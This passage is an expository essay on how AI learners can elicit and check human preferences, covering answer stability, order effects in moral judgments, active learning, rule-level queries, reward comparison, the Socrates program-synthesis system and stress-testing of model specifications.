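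A decision therefore needs reasons. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes a 1956 paper in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule, as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding. Reasons also show a learner how far to extend the answer. If the owner keeps the sculpture because a friend made it, the robot should probably keep a collage by the owner's child, but it has learned nothing about a wine-bottle lamp from a shop. If the owner gives no reason, the robot can safely apply the answer only to that sculpture.

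The person deciding an open case also needs authority, whereas anyone who knows the owner well can report what the owner meant. The owner's partner can tell the robot that rings were always supposed to stay. A passer-by can tell a driver that the park rule covers cars, but can't decide for everyone else whether it covers toy cars. Similarly, paid labelers can apply a client's settled rule, but if they decide an open case, they make policy for the client, often without anyone noticing.

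A robot that can't tell whether an answer was a discovery or a decision should at least record who gave it, when, for what reason and after which other questions. The date matters if the robot threw away a similar sculpture last week. If the owner had always meant such things to stay, the robot made a mistake and should look for the fault in its earlier hypotheses. If the owner decided only today, those hypotheses may have fitted everything that could be known then. In that case, the robot can use today's answer to decide what to do with the next sculpture, but not as evidence of the rule the owner had last week.

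## Testing whether answers about strange cases are stable

An owner who decides about the bottle-top sculpture on the spot might decide differently next week, or after looking at something else first. The robot can't tell whether the owner had an answer before it asked, but it can find out how easily the answer changes. An investigator could run five tests of this.

| Test | With the sculpture | What it can reveal |
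|---|---|---|
| Ask again later | Show the same picture in two weeks | Whether the owner was guessing or has changed their mind |
| Change the order | Ask about the wine-bottle lamp first | Whether the answer depends on the case before it |
| Reword the question | Ask "Shall I keep this?" instead of "Shall I throw this away?" | Whether the wording suggested the answer |
| Alter an irrelevant detail | Show the sculpture on a different rug | Whether the owner is responding to the object or to the picture |
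| Ask for confidence | Ask "How sure are you?" | Whether the owner expects to stand by the answer |

The investigator has to be right that the altered detail is irrelevant. An owner who would keep the sculpture if it were on the living-room rug but not if it were on the doormat may be assuming that somebody left it on the doormat to be thrown out.

Changing the order is difficult with only one owner, because they can see the sculpture for the first time only once. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly splitting a large group in half and giving each half a different order. A robot with one owner would need many pairs of similar objects, and would have to choose at random which object in each pair comes first.

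### What a repeated answer shows

Suppose the robot asks the owner the same yes-or-no question twice, and the two answers match 85% of the time. Suppose also that each answer is an independent draw, in which the owner gives their more frequent answer with probability p. The answers match if the owner gives the frequent answer both times or the rarer answer both times, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.85.

This gives p ≈ 0.92 or p ≈ 0.08, so the owner gives one answer about 92% of the time and the other about 8% of the time. The equation doesn't identify which answer fits the owner's rule, because an owner who is right 92% of the time and an owner who is right 8% of the time both repeat themselves 85% of the time. Repetition therefore measures only consistency, and the owner who mistakenly approves the removal of every used battery would get a perfect score.

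The calculation can also mislead if the 85% is an average over many people. If 70% of them always repeat their answer and the other 30% toss a coin, the average is again 85%, but nobody in the group has a p of 0.92. An investigator needs more than two answers from each person to tell these situations apart.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected up to twenty. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, each patient had four features: decades of life they would gain, child dependants, past drinking and past serious crimes. The second study used five features, including time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions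 and shuffled the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognize.

The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. On pairs that divided opinion, people gave their less frequent answer 10% to 18% of the time on average, which corresponds to a p between 0.82 and 0.90. Someone with a p of 0.82 would give different answers on two occasions about 30% of the time, so people's answers can seem reassuringly stable or worryingly unstable depending on which figure a researcher reports.

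The measure also overstates how stable people's answers are when they have no view. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would score about 62% on average, not 50%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

Accidental choices probably explain few of the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they took back their choice on fewer than 2% of the repeated pairs. People were less consistent on pairs that they found harder and took longer to answer.

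### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each patient now had eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and from this calculated how close each pair was to that person's decision boundary. Answers were less stable for pairs closer to the boundary.

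If people's answers changed only because of independent noise, answers given two weeks apart should agree as well as answers given a day apart. To check this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions overlapped less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that some people's way of deciding was gradually changing.

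Some participants seemed to consider fewer features as time went on, while others changed in no clear direction. A person who ends up looking only at years of life gained may have worked out what they care about, or may be tired of reading eight rows of figures. Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell the two apart from choices alone. They leave open whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some mixture or neither. This matters in practice because models trained on the least stable participants made 5% to 16% more errors in predicting their choices than models trained on stable participants, and the errors grew over time.

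Kidney patients described by rows of numbers suit this kind of test because they are easy to forget. The sculpture is memorable, so the owner may just repeat their earlier answer. The kidney pairs were also new combinations of familiar considerations, so they don't show how consistently people judge more fundamentally strange cases.

Instability is a particular problem for a learner that chooses its own questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), point out that active learning usually assumes that moral preferences don't shift over time or with the sequence of questions, that one of the learner's hypotheses can represent them, and that the answers contain little noise. In simulations that broke these assumptions, active learning sometimes did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. It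 was still useful when preferences were only slightly unstable and the hypotheses roughly fit them. One likely reason for the poor results is that the most informative pairs tend to lie near the person's decision boundary, where answers in the kidney studies were least stable.

### How the previous case affects the answer

Much of the research on order comes from philosophy, where philosophers have long used their judgments about imaginary cases as evidence for theories. Keith Lehrer devised one such case about whether a reliable belief is enough for knowledge. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, gave people a version in which a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature. Charles doesn't know this has happened. He comes to believe, correctly, that his room is at 71 degrees, but he has no other reason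 to think so. Participants rated how much they agreed that Charles knows the temperature, from 1 to 5.

Participants were less willing to say that Charles knows the temperature if they had just read about a chemistry professor who knows from a scientific journal that two disinfectants produce a poisonous gas. They were more willing if they had just read about a man who correctly predicts a coin toss because of a "special feeling" that is right only half the time. Swain and colleagues concluded that such unstable judgments are poor evidence for philosophical theories.

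Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, found a similar shift when people had to answer yes or no. But she also found that their judgments about clear cases were stable, and that they were more confident about the stable judgments. On her account, an order effect in the Charles case doesn't discredit judgments about cases in general, because people can tell to some extent which ones to trust.

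Later attempts to repeat these experiments had mixed results. Ziółkowski, in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019), reported that he could not reproduce the effect Swain and colleagues found. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, describes Ziółkowski's three attempts, one in Polish, and a still larger one with 1,626 people. The table includes that experiment and later repeats of both of Wright's.

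| Experiment | After clear knowledge | Charles case alone | After clear lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, average agreement (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Repeat with 1,626 people | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Wright's first experiment, share answering "he knows" | 40% | not tested | 55% |
| Repeat with 740 people | 41% | 39% | 57% |
| Wright's second experiment, share answering "he knows" | 57% | not tested | 84% |
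| Repeat with 555 people | 65% | 61% | 68% |

The original effect disappears in the larger sample. Wright's first result reappears, but her second shrinks to a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Wright's first experiment opened with a case about a real barn in a landscape full of fake ones, only 26% of people then said that Charles knows. In the repeat, 52% did, more than when people saw the Charles case alone. The direction of this order effect changed between experiments, so designers can't rely on it.

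### Moral philosophers and the runaway train

The evidence for order effects is much stronger in cases like the runaway train. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups on several kinds of moral case, and found order effects of similar size in all three. They then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), where they compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

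Every participant saw a case called Switch, in which someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. Each also saw either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five, or Drop, which replaces the shove with a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The average rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when people saw it first to 5.2 when they saw it second.

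Order also affected whether people gave Push and Switch the same rating. 45% did so if they had seen Push first, compared with 24% if they had seen Switch first.

Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the problem, or among the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Some of these subgroups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but nothing in the data suggests that experts are less affected.

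Another test of the same participants checked whether rewording a question changed their answers. They had to imagine a disaster that would kill several hundred people, and choose between a programme with a certain result and a riskier one with the same expected number of deaths. Among philosophers who saw this kind of case first, 79% chose the risky programme when the question gave the number who would "die", but only 32% did when it gave the number who would "be saved". Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

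Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's suggestion that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the certain programme sounds better in the first wording, and it is reasonable to answer differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the gap should then have been just as large for the second disaster people saw, but answers to that one moved closer to an even split. Even so, designers need to check that a new wording didn't change the question before they treat a changed answer as a sign of instability.

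An order effect may also arise because the first case helps people think about the second. Knobe describes Wiegmann and Waldmann's explanation that in Switch, people can concentrate on saving the five and pay little attention to the one who dies. They can't do this in Push, because killing the hiker is how the five survive. People who have just considered Push then notice the death in Switch as well. If this is right, considering Push reminds them of something that matters, and their later answer to Switch may be the more considered one.

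### Stable groups and unstable people

Knobe argued in 2019 that philosophical judgments vary surprisingly little between demographic groups, and in 2021 he argued the same about situations. He had expected the opposite, and says he can't explain the results. Much of his evidence comes from influential experiments whose results other researchers failed to reproduce with more people.

One experiment with 57 people seemed to show that a disgusting drink makes moral judgments much harsher, but a repeat with 1,137 people found almost no effect. An analysis of 51 studies of disgust and moral judgment, with 5,102 participants, found a small effect, which disappeared after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Another team reported that people accept more sacrifices for the greater good after solving puzzles that encourage reflection, but a repeat with 729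 people found no significant difference.

Knobe accepts that order affects judgments about Switch, but thinks the effect is narrow. Seeing Switch first has little or no influence on judgments about Push. Order also made no detectable difference in a case where someone pushes three people out of a train's path, which causes another person's death. Both sides therefore accept the best-established order effect but disagree about whether it is typical, and the failed replications favour Knobe on that point.

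Even a narrow effect matters if it covers the cases a learner presents. The runaway-train query that Reddy and colleagues imagined, which pits minimizing harm against never diverting harm onto a bystander, closely resembles Switch. People are more likely to judge diverting the train acceptable if they see Switch before Push, so a learner that presents Switch first is more likely to reject the rule against diverting harm than one that presents Push first.

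Knobe's kind of stability also differs from the kind a learner with one user needs. He shows that the distribution of answers across a group stays much the same from one situation to another. In an international survey he reanalysed, 47% of people said that someone in a universe where everything is determined in advance could have free will, and 53% said they couldn't. If everyone in a group answered a question by tossing a coin, the group would split about evenly each day, but about half its members would change their answers from one day to the next. A survey comparing separate groups would show stable answers, but a robot relying on one member would get an unreliable answer.

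So the kidney studies don't contradict Knobe. A person can change their mind about one pair in six while the share of people who prefer each patient stays the same. A company that asks thousands of people what its system should do may get a dependable average even if each person's answers are quite unstable. The household robot can't average across people, because it has to ask the same owner each time.

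### Using confidence to avoid repeating questions

Asking how sure the owner is takes only a few seconds and doesn't require showing the sculpture again. Wright's results suggest that the reply is useful, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers who claimed a stable opinion were just as easy to shift as the rest. Both results can hold, because people may judge fairly well how sure they are about one answer and still be wrong about how settled their views on the whole subject are. A designer should therefore ask how sure the owner is about this sculpture, not whether the owner has firm views about art made from rubbish.

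The robot could test how well the owner's confidence predicts stable answers by using cases it can easily repeat. Suppose it asks about 100 forgettable objects, such as old receipts and jars, and asks again a month later. If the owner repeats 97% of the answers they called "certain" and 70% of those they called "fairly sure", the robot has some basis for interpreting "fairly sure" when it asks about the sculpture. It would still have to assume that the owner's confidence predicts stability as well for strange objects as it does for receipts. Response times might help too, since slower answers in the kidney studies tended to be less stable.

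Measuring confidence has the same limitation as repeating the question. The owner will be certain about the battery until somebody explains what the robot does with it.

### One-step hypotheticals

Any test that asks another question may also change the person's view. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tried to limit this problem in a 2019 research agenda on how to combine a person's many partial preferences into a single description of what they want. He proposed using "one-step hypotheticals", short questions about situations the person hasn't encountered, which should bring out a preference without changing it. A long conversation is riskier, because a system that controls every step could lead the person to a conclusion they would never have reached alone.

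For the sculpture, a one-step hypothetical might be "If I found this on the floor, should I throw it away?" The robot would record the answer without going on to ask whether the friend would be hurt, whether the owner keeps other gifts, or whether a person who keeps gifts could consistently throw this one out. Those further questions may leave the owner with a firm view that depends a good deal on which questions the robot chose to ask.

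It is hard to tell whether a question reveals a preference or changes it. Philosophers seeing their first disaster case answered very differently depending on whether it used "die" or "be saved", even though each version was a single short question. A question must include some information for the answer to mean anything, but almost any information could influence the answer. If the robot captions the sculpture "made by your friend", the owner may be more inclined to keep it. Without the caption, the owner may not recognize the sculpture and may approve the loss of something they value.

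Someone who says "Oh, of course, Anna made that" after reading the caption has probably only been reminded of a preference they already had. This is less likely for an owner who had never thought about whether gifts deserve special treatment and now thinks they do. One way to investigate is to ask different people about the same case using different short questions. The robot could mention the friend in one question, the materials in another and the lack of shelf space in a third. If people want to keep the sculpture whichever version they hear, no single version can have produced the answer. If their answers follow whatever the question mentioned, the question probably influenced them heavily.

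An investigator can also check whether a hypothetical changes people's answers to other questions. After presenting the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people whether they accepted the general principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch before Push endorsed the principle, compared with 46% of those who had seen the cases in the opposite order. In the 2015 experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that went the other way and could easily be chance. The order of the cases clearly changed how people judged Switch, but the evidence that it changed their principles is weak.

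Armstrong's restriction also limits how well anyone can check an answer. A robot that asks its owner only one short question will influence the owner as little as possible, but it will have no second answer to compare with the first. With many similar users, a designer could ask each person one version of the question and compare answers across versions. With one owner, the robot must either leave the answer untested or ask again and risk partly shaping the owner's view of the sculpture through its questions.

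## Asking people to choose between rules instead of labelling cases

The robot could ask the owner about a rule, such as "Should I remove whatever is on the floor?", instead of asking about individual objects like rings and sculptures. A correct "yes" would settle every case, including cases nobody has thought of. This is an equivalence query, and with it the owner doesn't have to decipher grey smears or decide about odd objects one at a time.

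But a question about the rule is harder to answer than a question about the ring. Instead of looking at one object, the owner has to think of everything that might ever lie on the floor and check that the robot should remove it. An owner who doesn't think of the ring will say "yes". Soares's example of the animatronic dolls shows how easily people can overlook a case because it is too obvious to occur to them. A wrong "yes" also does more damage than a wrong label, because the learner stops asking.

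### Proposing a whole rule

People can easily find counterexamples when they know the true rule well. In Angluin's poker example, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. Any player can refute this with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks.

How much the learner gains from a "no" depends on which counterexample the person gives. Suppose the owner wants to keep exactly one of 1,024 old magazines. The robot proposes one, and the owner replies, "No, not that one." This counterexample is valid but eliminates only one hypothesis, so the robot could need 1,023 proposals. The owner could instead end the search immediately by pointing to the right magazine. Angluin's guarantees have to hold even when the owner gives unhelpful counterexamples.

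She also describes a much faster method based on a majority vote. The learner proposes a rule that includes a case only if more than half of the remaining hypotheses include it. Any counterexample therefore rules out at least half of the hypotheses, so 1,024 hypotheses take at most ten proposals. With the magazines, the robot would first propose keeping none of them, and the owner could refute this only by naming the right one.

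However, the majority's rule may not be one of the hypotheses, or anything a person could read. It might be a long list of objects with no obvious pattern, and the owner would have to check all of it. The proposals that eliminate the most hypotheses can therefore be the hardest to inspect.

Angluin's substitute, which tests each proposed rule on randomly drawn cases, easily misses rare mistakes, as the earlier calculation showed. The number of tests also has to grow with each proposal, because a learner that proposes many rules gives bad ones many chances to pass. To keep the total risk of accepting a rule with an error above ε below δ, the learner can allow a risk of δ/2^i for the i-th proposal, which takes

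(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε

tests. With ε and δ both at 5%, that is 74 tests for the first proposal and 199 for the tenth. With ε at one in a thousand, the first proposal alone takes about 3,700. The owner is back to labelling cases, nearly all of them ordinary, and may never see the ring.

Angluin also suggested that when cases are hard to generate, as with X-rays, the learner could describe a group of cases in words and ask about all of them together. A radiologist might find it easier to say whether every shadow with a certain kind of edge is suspicious than to judge a badly simulated X-ray.

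### Looking for one mistake

A learner can also make the search easier by giving the person a finite set of cases to look through. In the mistake queries that Balcan and Hanneke studied in 2012, the learner proposes labels for a set of real examples and asks for one that it got wrong. The robot could sort 200 photographs into "remove" and "leave" and ask the owner to point out a mistake. If a ring is in the wrong pile, the owner only has to notice it rather than imagine such a case. If the robot sorts by a majority vote of the remaining hypotheses, each mistake the owner finds eliminates at least half of them.

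*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) considers such queries impractical because the learner has to present essentially its whole dataset each time. It proposes region queries, which ask whether every example in some region has a given label. The robot might ask, "Should I leave everything on the hall table?" The person answers yes or no and doesn't have to give a counterexample.

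Their main illustration is again a straight line that separates "yes" points from "no" points on a plane. A learner can always draw two lines that divide the points into four regions, with about a quarter of the points in each. The unknown boundary can't pass through all four, so at least one region lies entirely on one side of it. The learner asks of each region whether it is all "yes" and whether it is all "no". These eight questions settle at least a quarter of the points, and the learner repeats the process on the rest. For the 1,024 cases arranged on a circle, this takes at most about 180 answers, while a learner restricted to labels of real cases may need 1,023.

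Kontonis and colleagues measure how complicated a family of regions is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the regions can divide in every possible way. If the hypotheses have VC dimension d, regions with a VC dimension of at most 6d are enough to label n examples with a number of questions proportional to d log n. But for some families of hypotheses, a learner limited to regions with a VC dimension of (d − 2)/3 or less needs a number of questions that grows like a power of n. For rules that combine several intervals, questions as simple as "Should I remove every newspaper between 10 and 15 days old?" are enough.

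This measures how easily the learner can describe a region, not how easily a person can check it. "Everything on the hall table" is a short description, but a "yes" is wrong if a single exception is under the pile of post. It is also unclear whether the owner means what is on the table now or whatever might be there next year. Some of Kontonis and colleagues' algorithms work even if the labeler answers about a larger set of cases than the learner has. Their proofs assume that labelers answer correctly, and they did not test the questions on people.

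### Choosing between reward functions

Comparing two rules is easier than searching one for exceptions, especially if the person can see what each rule leads to. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses such comparisons to learn a reward function.

In their example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy plane tickets. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first tells the assistant to minimize the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because none of the assistant's mistakes reminded her of them, so it later buys one she doesn't want.

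Alice in effect approved a rule after checking it on one set of flights. An earlier method, inverse reward design, would treat her approval only as evidence that the rule works well on those flights. This is more cautious, but the learner still wouldn't know what she thinks of overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the learner ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. The first picks the $6 overnight flight, and the second picks an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but she chooses the second function because its flight costs only $2 more and she would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight. The learner can now infer that she dislikes overnight flights.

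Asking a person to compare bad options gives the learner information that asking for the best one can't. Five candidate functions can be ranked in 120 orders, but a question about which is best has only five possible answers. In simulations, as few as five choices among small, randomly selected sets of functions led to better behaviour in new environments than a single choice among all of them.

Mindermann and colleagues expected that people might find some of these choices hard, because two functions that differ in many ways may lead to very different bad behaviours, with some differences favouring one function and some the other. So they also designed "feature queries", in which the learner fixes most of the weights and asks the person to set the remaining few. They imagined Alice moving a slider and watching how the chosen flight changes, so that she can judge the effect on particular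 flights without worrying about whether her weights would cause trouble elsewhere. The design is plausible, but they did not test it on people, since the answers in their experiments came from a formula.

### Socrates and the blurred faces

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested people in *Choose, Don't Label*. They built Socrates, a system for program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a user's examples. The hypotheses are all the programs that fit those examples, and Socrates uses multiple-choice questions to choose between them.

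Each question has a condition φ on the input and several options ψ₁ to ψₖ that describe possible outputs. In one example, the condition is that a table contains several rows for the same user, and the options are that the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Whenever the condition holds, each candidate program must match exactly one option, so an answer eliminates every program that doesn't match the chosen option.

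Socrates looks for the question Q with the highest score

DP(Q) − λC(Q).

The disambiguation power, DP(Q), is the share of candidates that the least informative answer would eliminate, which equals 1 minus the share in the largest group. With four equal groups, it is 0.75. C(Q) measures the question's complexity, for example by counting its basic conditions, and λ sets the trade-off in Socrates between disambiguation power and simplicity. λ is similar to the weight on realism in generated images, but it penalizes long questions rather than improbable ones.

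In the main example, another Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She supplies one edited photograph in which only her face is clear. She is also the only person in it who is smiling or blonde, and she is on the far left, so several other programs fit the photograph too. Socrates asks her to imagine a photograph of three people and say whose faces should stay clear.

| Program | Alice: blonde, smiling, not leftmost | Person X: not blonde, smiling, leftmost | Person Y: blonde, not smiling, not leftmost | Matching option |
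|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | clear | blurred | blurred | Only Alice |
| Blur anyone who isn't smiling | clear | clear | blurred | Alice and Person X |
| Blur anyone who isn't blonde | clear | blurred | clear | Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone except the leftmost person | blurred | clear | blurred | None of the above |

If these four programs are the only candidates, any answer leaves just one. A photograph without Person Y would be easier to imagine, but the first and third programs would then give the same result, so DP would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Suppose complexity is the number of attributes, which is nine with Person Y and six without. At λ = 0.05, the score is 0.30 with Person Y and 0.20 without, so Socrates would ask about three people. At λ = 0.1, the scores are −0.15 and −0.10, so it would leave out Person Y.

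Searching for the condition and the options together would take too long, so Socrates searches in stages. For each pair of programs, it finds conditions that guarantee different results, then combines conditions to separate as many pairs as possible without making the description too long. It groups the programs by their behaviour under the combined condition, merges the groups into at most four of similar size, and finds the shortest statement that distinguishes each group from the rest. A language model then translates the condition and options into English.

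The photograph exists only as a description, so there is no image that people might fail to read. Barnaby and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to generate an image that meets a given set of logical conditions. Their question is still about a single case, though a very schematic one, while the question about tables covers a whole class of inputs.

"None of the above" selects the fourth program, so it can't serve as an "I don't know". Suppose Alice wants to keep herself and her daughter clear, but none of the candidates has a condition about her daughter. If she chooses "None of the above" because the question doesn't mention her daughter, Socrates will keep the rule about the leftmost person. A fifth option, such as "My rule isn't about any of this", would let her report the problem.

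Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks: 80 on tables, 15 on nested data files, 37 on image editing and 25 on image search. An oracle that always answered correctly stood in for the user. Socrates found the intended program every time, usually after four to six questions. Rival systems that asked for the correct output for particular inputs succeeded on 76% to 78% of the table and data-file tasks and 86% of the image tasks. They failed mostly because they stopped asking once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed collection of inputs, even though the programs still differed on others. Angluin's random tests have the same weakness.

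Eighteen computer science students then answered questions from Socrates and from the rival systems. The table shows how many they answered correctly.

| Task | Multiple-choice questions | Input-output questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Nested data files | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

Guessing is easier with multiple choice, but guessing can't explain the difference. If everyone who didn't know the answer picked one of the four options at random, about 85% of people must have known it. The two kinds of question took about the same time overall, though multiple choice was significantly faster for tables, where the alternative was typing out a table.

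Many of the input-output mistakes were slips by participants who understood the rule. One person miscounted the messages sent to an address, and others missed a small, partly hidden bicycle in the background of a photograph. A less clear case came from a task in which participants had to build a dictionary matching each object's name to its ID. One object had no ID. The intended program listed it with an empty value, but one participant left it out. Barnaby and colleagues' excerpt of the instructions doesn't mention missing IDs, so this may have been a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. A wrong multiple-choice answer would not have given this clue to what the participant was thinking.

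Mistakes add up over a series of questions, even at 88.5% accuracy, because Socrates permanently discards every program that conflicts with an answer. If mistakes are independent, the intended program remains after four questions with a probability of 0.885⁴, or 61%. At 64.1% accuracy, that probability is only 17%. The learner could instead lower the probability of conflicting programs without eliminating them, as Chen and colleagues' method does for noisy labels. At 88.5% accuracy, an evenly split multiple-choice question with four options would still yield 1.3 bits if the mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. That is more than a yes-or-no question yields when people always answer it correctly.

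The study measured how well people can answer questions about an intention somebody gave them. Participants read a description of the task, saw an example and had two minutes to ask about it. They didn't have to work out what they wanted, and the intended program was always among the candidates. The robot's owner has no such description, and the rule "remove rubbish, except things a friend has made" may not be among the robot's hypotheses.

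### From disagreement over cases to a question about the rule

Socrates needs programs that a computer can analyse exactly. Recent systems use language models to find where a rule written in ordinary language is unclear, then ask about that part.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this to database requests in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*. A language model translates a user's request, such as "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", into SQL, the language that databases use. In their example, this request has four reasonable translations with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the initial uncertainty is 1.92 bits. Three search only the sales department, and the fourth also includes marketing. Asking which departments the user meant would reduce the uncertainty to 1.2 bits on average, a gain of 0.72. Asking whether "after 2020"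 includes people who joined during 2020 is the better choice because the translations split 60/40 on it, for a gain of 0.97 bits.

Qiu and colleagues would ask the user to choose between "> 2020" and "≥ 2020". The system could get the same information by asking, "Should the list include someone who joined in March 2020?" A user who is unsure what the symbols mean for dates will probably find the question about a case easier. The question about the rule has an advantage only if the user thinks in such terms. Neither question helps with a request for "top performers" if the user hasn't decided whether to judge performance by sales figures or customer ratings.

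*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of asking experts about a much larger rule. The rule was a codebook, which defines labels and explains how to apply them. Two education researchers had written it for 29 things that mathematics tutors do when talking to students, then spent six months labelling transcripts, discussing disagreements and revising it. The study had six language models apply the earliest version to 6,595 new remarks by tutors. It then used the remarks on which the models disagreed most to get further input from the same experts in three ways.

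In the first, a language model rewrote the codebook entries, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited the changes. In the second, the model wrote questions about the rules, such as what a label requires, what it excludes and how it differs from a similar one. The experts answered these without seeing the remarks that had prompted them. In the third, each expert labeled 60 disputed remarks and explained why, and the model turned the explanations into rules. Six language models then applied each resulting codebook to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labeled.

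| Codebook | Agreement with the experts' labels | Average time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% | – |
| Experts review proposed changes | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer questions about rules | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label cases and give reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | – |

The ranges cover different ways of using the same answers. Questions about rules worked best, at 60.5%, when the model could revise 25 entries instead of 12. That is the fairest figure to compare with the 64.9% for labelling cases, where the model revised 24. Both experts found questions about rules the most demanding, rating the mental effort 7 out of 7, against an average of 3.5 for labelling. But they gave those questions top marks for raising important distinctions they hadn't considered. Such questions may be useful to people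 who are still working out a rule, even if they are a less efficient way to record one.

The results favour labelling cases with reasons, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the question's form. The experts labelled cases last, after reviewing changes and answering questions in earlier weeks. There were only two experts, and they had already spent months on the task. The measure of success was agreement with their labels, which suits a method based on labels. He and colleagues had no condition in which experts labelled cases without giving reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed.

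*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for unclear rules on a still larger scale. AI companies publish specifications that describe how their language models should behave, and the principles in them can conflict. The researchers randomly paired values from a list of more than 3,000 and had language models write over 410,000 requests that set the paired values against each other. In one, a user preparing for a board meeting wants a paragraph that promises a 50% saving from moving to cloud computing, with no caveats.

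Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote a scale from 0 to 6, which the researchers used to measure how strongly each answer favoured either value. The researchers then used three models as judges to check whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. At least one of five very different answers should be acceptable, so if all five violate a rule, the rule may be contradictory. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests with low disagreement and on 9.7% of those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read through such cases and found principles that contradicted each other. In other cases, very different answers all passed, which suggests that the specification doesn't indicate which is better.

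The judges often disagreed about what the specification required, with each pair giving the same verdict about 70% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Some of these disagreements came from different readings of a principle's wording, so they also show where the specification needs clarification.

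No people answered any of these requests. The method can show a company which parts of its specification to reconsider, but not how to resolve a conflict, so someone still has to decide whether the assistant should write the paragraph for the board meeting. If the specification's writers never ranked following instructions against honesty about savings, they will be making a new decision rather than reporting one they had already made, as with the toy cars in Hart's park.

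### Accepting a rule and rejecting its consequences

People may sincerely approve a rule and then object to its results. The robot's owner might agree to "remove rubbish, wherever it is" and be upset when the bottle-top sculpture disappears. Alice approved a reward function and then got an overnight flight she didn't want. If this happens often, a learner can infer less from answers about rules than it might seem.

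A study by He and colleagues offers some evidence that people can approve a rule that doesn't lead to the judgments they make about cases. In one version, they changed only twelve entries in the early codebook, replacing them with wording that the experts had read and approved. Agreement with the experts' own labels fell slightly, from 53.4% to 52.0%. Even the codebook the experts had written themselves reproduced only 57.8% of their labels.

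These figures exaggerate how much the experts contradicted themselves, because language models applied the codebooks and may have misread rules that the experts understood. The experts also never went back to change a label they had agreed on, even if they later revised the rule. Still, the mismatch matters whether the experts or the models caused it, because someone who approves a rule for a machine to follow gets the machine's interpretation of that rule.

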